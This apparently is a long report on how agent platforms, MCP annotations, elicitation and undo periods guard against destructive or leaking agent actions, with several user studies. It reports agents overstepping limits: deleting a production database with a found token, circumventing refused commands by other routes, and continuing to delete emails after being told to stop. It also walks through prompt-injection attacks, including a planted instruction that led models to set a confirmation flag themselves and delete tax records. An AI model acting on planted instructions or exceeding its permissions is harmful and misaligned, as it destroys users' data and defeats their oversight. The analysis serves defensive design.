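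An out-of-band confirmation would have required Crane's own approval, but requiring one for every deletion would be expensive. Suppose a company's scripts create a temporary database to test each code change and delete it afterwards, 40 times a day. At the earlier figure of 50 cents per question, confirming these deletions would cost $20 a day to protect data that nobody wants. A script that finished at midnight would also have to wait until someone woke up. The user Someone1234 concluded that requiring a human step for all destructive calls would defeat the purpose of having them in an API.

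Railway could adopt a narrower rule that requires approval only for deleting production volumes and lets scripts delete test databases freely. Its customers already divide their projects into environments, so it has much of the information it would need. Some companies replace production volumes automatically and would need an exemption, but a company that deletes a live database once a year would hardly notice the approval step.

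### Undo in place of a question

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that deletions through the API would now also be reversible for 48 hours. In this kind of deletion, called a soft delete, the provider marks the volume as deleted but keeps the data until the period ends. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. It did not announce a confirmation step for the API, although its dashboard requires one before deleting a project and its own agent shows the user destructive changes for review.

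With this choice, scripts can send the same call as before and carry on. The customer has to act only when a deletion was wrong. Nobody has to spot the mistake in advance, which is usually much harder than noticing that a database is gone.

The rule for when to ask can be extended to compare the two. With an undo period, the expected loss from each deletion is:

p × [n × r + (1 − n) × L]

As before, p is the probability that the call is wrong and L is the loss if nobody corrects it. The new terms are n, the chance that someone notices in time, and r, the cost of the interruption and repair.

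In an example with invented figures, a database is worth $20,000, 0.5% of deletions are wrong, and a repair costs $200. Without protection, the expected loss is $100 per deletion. If the company can undo deletions and notices 95% of the wrong ones within 48 hours, the expected loss falls to $5.95. If a person must confirm each deletion instead and catches 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the expected loss is $86.90, including 50 cents for asking. The person would have to catch about 95% of wrong deletions to do as well as undo.

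The advantage of undo disappears for data that people seldom look at. If the database is an archive and the chance of noticing the deletion within 48 hours is 10%, the expected loss with undo is $90.10. The expected loss with a confirmation is slightly lower even at the poor detection rate, and much lower if the person reads the confirmation.

The length of the period therefore matters. PocketOS would have been safe with 48 hours, because its customers were at work on Saturday and the founder noticed within minutes. A company that closes for the weekend could lose a volume on Friday evening and not notice until Monday, after the data had gone. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes a similar feature at Roboflow, which makes image-recognition tools and keeps deleted items for 30 days. Longer storage costs more, and it is unwelcome when the customer has a good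 reason to want the data gone, for example because a former client has asked for personal records to be erased.

The agent also has to be unable to disable undo. If a provider lets the same token empty the trash or shorten the recovery period, an agent trying to free up space can do both. Roboflow lets its customers control who may delete and who may restore each type of item, so they can at least separate the two permissions.

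A soft delete for volumes also doesn't cover every way of destroying the data on them, so Abdelwahab's statement that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is true only of volume deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad described losing data to a command run inside the database. There was no deleted volume to restore, so the customer had to ask whether Railway's disaster backups held a copy. An agent with the database password could do the same damage without calling Railway's API.

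### Actions that nobody can undo

This remedy suits deletion because the provider controls the data throughout, so Railway can promise to keep a deleted volume for two days. A bank that has sent a payment no longer holds the money, and getting it back may depend on the recipient, who may have spent it. The bank could wait before sending the payment to give the customer time to cancel, but then the payment arrives late. If a payment has to go through immediately, the customer can only stop a mistake before the bank sends it.

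Disclosure is even harder to undo, because the recipient can copy the data and the original owner cannot tell how many copies exist. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that Railway dealt with in October 2026. The attacker stole a credential meant only for software builds, found that another internal system accepted it, and eventually obtained secrets from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces. A 48-hour period could not make those secrets private again. Railway made the stolen tokens useless by invalidating every user's token. Passwords and keys can also be invalidated after a leak, but medical records cannot.

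This undermines the common practice of treating calls that only read data as safe and calls that delete it as dangerous. Once deletions can be undone, reading data may be more dangerous than deleting it. An agent that wrongly deletes a volume can cause an outage until someone restores it, but if an agent reads a customer list and pastes it into a public bug report, the disclosure is permanent.

For such actions, the customer needs either a confirmation beforehand or a token that does not permit them. Railway has improved the tokens for agents that connect through its newer login system. The user chooses which projects to share, and Railway says the access tokens expire after an hour. But the older kind is still available. In November 2026, Railway's documentation still described an account token that can do anything its owner can do. Railway has also added access groups to control which people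 can see a project, but these do not change what a workspace token can reach. If an agent found a token like Crane's today, a volume it deleted would take 48 hours to disappear, but the agent could still use the token's other powers immediately.

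## MCP tool annotations: the provider describes, the client decides

A client can hold back a dangerous call only if it can tell which calls are dangerous. When the PocketOS agent deleted the company's database, the only sign of danger was the word "volumeDelete" inside a web request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, lets providers describe such dangers in advance. The provider, or anyone else who knows its API, writes an MCP server, a program that offers the API's operations to agents as tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, and can also have tool annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive".

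Under CHEQ, the provider decides which calls need confirmation and holds them until the user answers. With tool annotations, the provider only describes its tools. The client decides whether to ask the user, and it doesn't have to read the annotations.

### Four labels and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four true-or-false labels for a tool's behaviour since March 2025. If the server's author leaves one out, a default applies. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post by MCP's maintainers, calls these defaults "deliberately cautious".

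| Label | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add to them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content, such as the web | True |

According to Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations*, the destructive label matters only for tools that are not read-only. The idempotent label helps a client decide what to do when a reply gets lost. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a program that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgment and tries again, so the customer pays twice if the first payment went through.

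Suppose a client trusts a hosting company that has labelled its server's "list_volumes" tool as read-only and its "delete_volume" tool as destructive. The client therefore runs "list_volumes" without asking the user. Before running "delete_volume", it shows the user which volume the agent wants to delete and waits for an answer.

A third tool, "migrate_volume", has no labels. Its name suggests it copies data to another machine, but it might also erase the original. Under the defaults, the client has to assume the tool may destroy something, so it asks for confirmation. If the reply to an approved migration gets lost, the client should not repeat the call automatically.

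A client that does not trust the company should ask the person to confirm before it uses any of the three tools, because even "list_volumes" might do more than its name and label suggest.

### Why the labels are only hints

A server's developer usually has more information than the client about what the server's tools do. But anyone can publish a server, and a dishonest developer can label a tool read-only when it deletes files.

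Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the annotations were first proposed. He thought they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A stricter note in the protocol's published code, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. In practice, according to the maintainers' post, most clients trust a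 server once the user has installed it.

The cautious defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. A client that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so adding the destructive label doesn't change its decision. Only a label that marks the tool as harmless can save the user a confirmation prompt, and a dishonest author would choose that label. The labels are therefore most useful when the client has another reason to trust the server. If the same company runs both, for example, the labels can spare employees from confirming every lookup.

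Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest using tool annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, or as one input to a company's wider rules. They write that annotations cannot make a model resist planted instructions and "aren't enforcement". To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running programs.

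The maintainers propose asking whether each new label is a hint or a contract. They say that if a label's value depends on its being true, the guarantee belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. The existing read-only label is doubtful by that test, because skipping a confirmation based on it is safe only if the label is true.

A tool's written description raises a similar problem, because the model relies on it when choosing a tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the description and the code can lead an agent to call the wrong tool.

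### What the labels leave out

Even an honest author cannot use these four labels to describe some important risks, such as how much an action will cost. The maintainers advise authors to set the destructive label to false for operations that only add something. An airline's booking tool adds a booking, so its author could label it non-destructive even if it sells non-refundable tickets for $1,200.

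Trofimov and Novikov point out that none of the annotations describes how to reverse a call. A tool for deleting Railway volumes would have carried the same destructive label before and after Railway introduced its 48-hour recovery period, even though the expected loss from a mistake fell sharply.

Each label applies to a tool, not to a particular call, so "delete_volume" has the same label whether the agent wants to delete a temporary test database or the one customers are using. A client that followed the label would ask for confirmation in both cases, even though only the second deletion could do much harm.

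Labels that could change from call to call would address this, and the Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group has them on its agenda. The group is also considering six proposals for new or changed annotations, but it can only make recommendations. The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies adopting agents want more labels than the protocol has. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early proposal because he could not see what a client would do differently with the new labels.

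The four labels have not changed since then. The list of changes for MCP's July 2026 specification doesn't include them, and the draft of the next version has only minor changes, none of them to the labels.

### Danger in the combination of tools

The maintainers' post also discusses a risk that no single server can describe. An agent could leak data if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

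Suppose a traveller's agent can read hotel reviews, search her email and open web pages. An attacker posts a review with a hidden instruction to find her bank account number in her email and open a page on the attacker's site with the number in the web address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's site receives the number as part of an ordinary page request.

All three tools could truthfully be labelled read-only, because none of them changes anything. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run all three without asking the traveller to confirm. The review site and the email provider would each receive one normal request, and neither could tell that the two requests were part of a theft.

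The post describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and could also run code on the user's computer. MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several servers in one session, but it did not create this danger, because a tool for running code is just as risky when it is built into the client.

Every call goes through the client, so it can detect when a session has included both untrusted content and private data. It could let the agent run freely until that point, then require approval for any call that might send data out. The open-world label can help identify tools that interact with external systems. None of the four labels identifies private data, although GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed sensitivity labels that would.

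Such a rule would also interrupt ordinary work. An agent that had read the traveller's email and a few reviews would need her approval to look up a restaurant's opening hours. But it would be asking for approval when the danger is real, which a rule based on each tool separately cannot identify.

### How many tools have labels, and how accurate they are

Estimates of how many tools carry labels vary widely because researchers have sampled different kinds of servers. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory. They received tool lists from 4,838 servers, and 74.0% of the 98,291 tools listed had at least one of the four labels. One publisher provided 45.0% of the tools and had set all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, the share with any label was 52.8%.

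Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew a random sample of 400 servers that users install on their own computers. He could start 195 of them, which offered 2,766 tools. Of these tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in an earlier hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. On each server, either all the tools had annotations or none did. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%, much lower than the 41.2% in Afsar's sample.

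These figures overstate how much information clients get about danger. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, 65.8% of tools had a value for the destructive label, but most of those tools were read-only, which made the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

Few researchers have checked whether the labels are true, since this requires examining the code, not just the list of tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, used language models to classify a sample of tools, and identified 269 as destructive. Their results imply that about 5.4% of destructive tools are labeled safe and have no confirmation step on the server. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when they include tools that their automated search had missed.

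Some of these labels may be correct under MCP's own definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, but a tool's author could reasonably describe both as adding something. Human reviewers also found that the language models had classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The share of false labels is therefore uncertain, but an unwanted payment harms the user even if the tool's label was correct.

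### What clients do with the labels

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 open-source clients and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, and seven asked the user before running one. Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, used the destructive label to decide whether to ask. VS Code, one of the seven that ask, skips the question for tools labelled read-only.

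MCP's cautious defaults therefore have no effect in most of these clients, which run an unlabelled tool just as they would a read-only one. The maintainers' post from March describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, which may be true among clients that use annotations.

Server developers often rely on clients to ask the user for confirmation. The developers of an MCP server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's own confirmations by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

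To see how server and client behaviour combine, the researchers paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 clients that were finished applications. They then calculated what would happen if either side changed its behaviour.

| Behaviour | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
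| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every client can pass on a server's question | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every client asks unless a label declares the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person can answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The percentages are shares of tool-and-client pairs, not of actual calls, so a popular client counts no more than an obscure one. The tools in the last column are not typical of harmless tools, because Yao and colleagues' search had first flagged them as possibly destructive. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the current share of pairs in which the tool runs without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%.

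The largest improvement would come from clients following MCP's existing defaults. But users would then get many more confirmation prompts for harmless tools, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that users would miss more of the dangerous calls as the number of prompts grew. Some of the calls that Yao and colleagues count as approved would therefore be ones that users hadn't read.

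Another option is to remove the dangerous tools for the session. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which the maintainers say about 17% of its users have switched on. This avoids confirmations, but the agent can only look things up.

### When the server stops the call

Instead of relying on labels, a server can request input from the user through elicitation, which Model Context Protocol (2025) added to MCP in June of that year. At first, the server had to keep a connection open while it waited, which was awkward for services spread across many machines.

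The July 2026 specification replaced that method with multi round-trip requests, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). The client sends a call, and the server ends it by returning a result marked "input required", with the question for the user and usually a block of data called the request state. The client gets an answer and sends the call again with the answer and the unchanged request state. The server then has everything it needs to finish the operation, even if a different machine handles the second call.

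This gives a provider much of the control that CHEQ is designed to offer. Supabase, which hosts databases, told Model Context Protocol (2026) that the change would let its tools ask a person to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data, which they could not easily do before.

The server cannot verify that a person answered. The specification says the client gathers the answer "from the user or other sources", and the server receives only the client's message that the user accepted. An MCP client could send that message automatically because of a setting or a bug. Under CHEQ, the server would get a signed record of the user's decision.

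If the request state affects what the user may do, the server must protect it against tampering. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call in the state, so the server can check that the answer belongs to this user and this call. If an approval should work only once, the server has to keep track of that itself.

The server also must not send a question to a client that has not declared support for elicitation. In that case, the server has to refuse the call, run it without asking, or ask another way, such as through its own web page. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that used elicitation by default. When the client could not pass on the question, 30 of them ran anyway, 100 accepted a confirmation flag that the model could set, and the other 38 refused.

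A flag offers little protection, as Yao and colleagues showed with a test server for deleting notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete her tax records too. The server required "confirm=true" for every deletion. When the planted text did not mention this setting, the models tried to delete the tax records 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting it themselves. All five models tested were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the tax records.

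Refusing the call is safer, but the server cannot detect whether the client has already shown the user its own confirmation dialog. If every server required elicitation, many would reject calls that the user had just approved. Yao and colleagues suggest letting clients declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody was asked. The server would then have to rely on the client's description of itself, much as a client now has to rely on a server's labels.

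### OpusDNS: one rule, two ways to approve

OpusDNS, which registers internet domain names, checks for approval on its server and uses different approval methods for different clients. Its *Approvals and confirmations* says the MCP server requires approval for every operation except reads, which include checking whether a name is available. OpusDNS classifies the operations itself, and the client cannot relax the rule.

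Suppose an agent tries to renew acme-labs.com for a year. In Claude Code and Claude's desktop and web apps, the server returns the new "input required" result. The client shows the user the question and sends back the answer with the request state. OpusDNS says the model never holds an unapproved token in this process.

For Cursor, VS Code and ChatGPT, the server instead sends the model a confirmation token, with an instruction to ask the user and then repeat the call with the token. The model can therefore complete the renewal without asking the user.

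On both paths, OpusDNS ties the token to the signed-in user, the client, the granted scopes and the exact details of the action. The token expires after about five minutes and works only once. For a bulk operation, it also covers the full list of domains. If a user approves a change to 412 domains and someone adds another before the agent repeats the call, the server requires a new confirmation.

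The token shows that the agent is repeating the same action, but OpusDNS concedes that on the second path it "cannot verify that a human saw it". OpusDNS still claims that prompt engineering cannot bypass its gate, which is true only in the sense that the agent must present a valid token. A model following a planted instruction could receive the token and send it straight back. PocketOS was using Cursor, so a gate like this at Railway would have given the same agent the token it needed to complete the deletion.

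The first path is much better protected against the model, although OpusDNS still has to trust the client to show the question. The question is also less specific than the token behind it. In the company's sample, the token covers renewing acme-labs.com for one year, but the message to the user omits the domain name and the price. It describes the action as "Renew a domain" and warns that it "can create costs, writes data, can delete or transfer resources".

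The warning about deleting or transferring appears on every renewal because renewing a domain held with another company also transfers it to OpusDNS. A customer who renews domains regularly will usually see the warning when nothing is being transferred, and may learn to ignore it. The server has the name of the domain the agent is trying to renew, so it could at least include that name in the question.

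The gate also covers only calls that pass through the MCP server. An agent that found a key for the underlying API could call it directly, as the PocketOS agent did at Railway.

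## Agent platforms: default rules, developer settings and user approvals

Under MCP, whoever writes the client decides when it asks the user for approval. Many agent developers don't write the whole client themselves but build on a platform, a service that runs the model and handles its API calls. The platform's owner sets the defaults, and those set by Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic differ.

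### Four default rules

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Developers can connect it to an outside API through a plugin. By default, Copilot shows users the data it is about to send to the plugin and asks them to allow or decline it. For some operations, Microsoft also offers an "always allow" option, which lets users stop Copilot from asking about that operation again.

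Whether Copilot offers the user "always allow" normally depends on the HTTP method, the verb at the start of every web request. GET retrieves information, POST usually submits something new, PUT and PATCH change a record, and DELETE removes one. Copilot offers the option for GET but not for the other four.

The plugin developer can override this default for any operation with a flag called x-openai-isConsequential in the API description, a file that lists the API's operations for other programs. Setting the flag to true removes the "always allow" option, and setting it to false adds it. In Microsoft's example, Copilot asks for confirmation every time it creates a reminder with POST, unless the developer has set the flag to false. Microsoft tells developers to set it to true for any operation with side effects, but leaves the decision to them.

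The flag's name comes from OpenAI, which uses it in GPT Actions. GPT Actions connect custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a purpose) to outside APIs. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT treats GET operations as not consequential and all others as consequential.

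The flag still applies to GPT Actions, but OpenAI intends to retire custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Configuring actions in GPTs*. The standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, though some government and deferred workspaces have until 11 February 2027. Creators can move a GPT to OpenAI's newer plugins, but its custom actions do not transfer.

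ChatGPT's newer apps use permission settings instead. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always ask", "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions", and company administrators can choose the setting for each app. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves some changes automatically and may ask about or refuse others. So OpenAI now makes a judgment that the flag left to whoever wrote the API description. Microsoft's documentation still includes the flag.

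In Amazon Bedrock Agents, the developer switches on user confirmation for individual actions, which AWS recommends as a defence against prompt injection (AWS, *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*). When the model selects one of these actions, Bedrock sends the details to the developer's application, which asks the user to confirm or deny it. If the developer forgets to switch confirmation on for a dangerous action, the action runs without the user being asked. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and renamed it Agents Classic (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*).

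In Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs companies' agents for them, the default depends on where a tool comes from. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, built-in tools run without confirmation, including a shell, which runs commands on a computer. Tools from MCP servers wait for approval, so that a tool added to a server later cannot run unnoticed. The developer can change the default for a whole set of tools or for a single tool.

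| Platform | Default | Who can change it | Who asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask, with "always allow" offered for GET only | Plugin developer | Copilot |
| GPT Actions | "Always allow" offered for GET only | Builder of the GPT | ChatGPT |
| Bedrock Agents Classic | Run without asking | Agent developer | Developer's application |
| Claude Managed Agents | Run built-in tools, ask before MCP tools | Agent developer | Developer's application |

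Because Anthropic divides tools by source, a dangerous call can run without approval. An agent that calls a hosting company's "delete_volume" tool through MCP has to wait for approval, but the same deletion sent as a web request from the shell runs immediately if the shell can reach the internet and the agent has a token. The PocketOS agent sent this kind of direct request. A developer can require approval for every shell command, as one of Anthropic's examples does, but the user then gets many more prompts.

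Bedrock and Managed Agents receive only a message from the developer's application, so they cannot verify that a person answered. An MCP server that uses elicitation cannot verify this either.

An airline has little influence over any of these settings. It can publish an API description that marks bookings as consequential, but a GPT's builder can paste the description into OpenAI's editor and change the flag. The airline would receive the same call whether or not the flag was changed. Some builders want to turn confirmation off. In an OpenAI forum thread, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, one developer reported that setting the flag to false worked for a POST request, and another called this "a game changer".

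### Where the HTTP method misleads

Every web request has an HTTP method, so Microsoft can base a default on it without knowing anything about the API behind a plugin. But the method is only a rough guide to what the request does.

Many APIs accept long or sensitive searches by POST, because a GET request normally carries its search terms in the web address, which has a limited length and often ends up in server logs. If a traveller's agent used POST to search for a trip through four cities for three passengers, Copilot would ask her to confirm every such search and would not offer "always allow". After confirming ten searches, she may well approve the eleventh prompt without reading it, and that prompt could be for the booking.

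The plugin developer can fix this by marking the search as not consequential. That doesn't work for an API like Railway's, where every request goes to the same web address, because an API description would list that address as a single POST operation. The developer would have to choose between a prompt each time the agent looks up a project's name and an "always allow" button that also covers deleting databases.

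The opposite mistake is more serious. Suppose a clinic's API returns a patient's medical record in response to a GET request. The patient wants to know the date of her last vaccination, so she clicks "always allow". Her agent can now fetch her psychiatric notes without asking her. Copilot's prompt does not help much here, because it shows the data being sent, perhaps only a patient number, and not the sensitive data that comes back. If the agent later reads a web page with a planted instruction, it may send the record to a stranger.

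*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoids this mistake by labelling what a tool does separately from how sensitive its data is. Reading a bank record is then labelled as both a read and a use of financial data. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and uses a Claude model to assign these labels from each tool's name, description and inputs.

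Yan tested several labelling methods against the judgments of three human annotators on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult. The model identified the complete set of actions for 72.5% of the tools, compared with 16.7% for a method that sorted tools into "read", "write" and "admin". The model scored 69% on the 100 tools Yan had not used to refine its instructions.

The model's labels still weren't accurate enough to rely on. In a simulation where users banned one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan did not test tools with intentionally misleading descriptions.

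### What "always allow" covers

A user who clicks "always allow" approves all later calls after seeing only one. For example, if the developer of an airline plugin has marked bookings as not consequential, a traveller who clicks "always allow" on an $80 flight lets the agent book a $1,200 flight later without asking.

AWS advises companies to limit a standing approval to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and to make it easy to revoke. For high-risk operations, it recommends either not allowing standing approvals or asking again at set intervals. It says companies should not offer approvals that cover every future use of an operation. For the traveller, a button labelled "always allow flights under $100" would be better.

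Many programmers give agents broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or call an API. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

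*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. One such prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. The study can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people don't report sessions where nothing went wrong.

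Refusing a request has a much narrower effect than choosing "always allow". For example, if a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent may still delete the files one by one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit.

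### Rules that users write in advance

A user can also set rules before the agent starts. In Claude Code, these rules can allow certain tool calls, block them or make the agent ask first. Anthropic says the rules that block calls or require asking still apply when other prompts are off. The client's code enforces the rules, whereas an instruction in the chat works only if the model follows it. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

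Yan tested whether people without a software background would benefit from writing rules. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, calendar changes and an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Yan had registered the main analyses in advance.

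One group approved or denied each action. A second group answered only the ten questions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them, which covered all seven unrequested actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person during the day |
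|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

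Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules decided very little in advance. When the agent asked about unrequested actions, participants approved 133 of 199 (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The comparison of approval rates is a little unfair to the group with rules, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those questions. But the result for bank transactions is similar when everyone is counted, as the agent read them for 17 of the 35 people with rules and 12 of the 34 who had to approve each action.

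Yan's definition of an unrequested action is also debatable. It includes the agent's call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed, perhaps because they found it useful. Without that call, participants with rules approved 61% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve each action. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

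Rules can still be useful, since a "never" rule blocked every action it covered. But people seldom chose "never", perhaps because they could imagine sometimes wanting the action. For example, a traveller who forbids all spending cannot use her agent to book a flight. Rules with amounts or named recipients might be easier to commit to, though Yan did not test them.

### Whether people read the prompts

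Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and the company's August figure was 97%. These rates alone don't show that people are careless, though people often cite high rates as evidence of fatigue. If one command in 200 is wrong, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.5% of them.

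*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working, and not necessarily because their trust is growing. To distinguish such approvals from good judgment, researchers have to include some requests that people should refuse. Anthropic did this in its experiment with paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

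The people in Yan's study who saw every action did much better than those testers, blocking almost 60% of the unrequested ones. They answered only 18 questions, each of which described the action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount. Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the effect of fatigue from that of wording, but they show how much the chance of catching a mistake can vary. If the agent makes a mistake 0.5% of the time on the $1,200 flight, a question is worth about $3.60 when people catch 60% of mistakes and 82 cents when they catch 13.6%.

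*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the wording of approval prompts more directly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

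The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's original instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
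| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the user could see from the prompt that report.csv came from the full invoices and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising that information was uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% credible interval included zero.

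Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would have at work. They also made only 12 decisions each, too few to show the effects of a long day. With the best prompt, they still let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

Users also took twice as long to answer the better prompt as the short description. That adds about 14 minutes a day for someone who answers 50 prompts. The extra time may be worthwhile before the agent sends invoices to an outsider, but hardly before every file search, so a detailed prompt is practical only if the agent rarely has to ask.

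### Automated review and sandboxes

An agent can ask the user less often if an automated reviewer handles routine calls. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code as auto mode, and on 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate model decides whether to allow or block each call that could do real damage. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

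The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually appear. This partly addresses AWS's objection to using a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent.

In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% and missed 116. The human testers caught only six of those 116, so asking a person about every command that auto mode allowed would have added almost nothing. Because the testers performed poorly, this result is weak evidence of what a careful expert would add.

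Auto mode does less well when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic employees.

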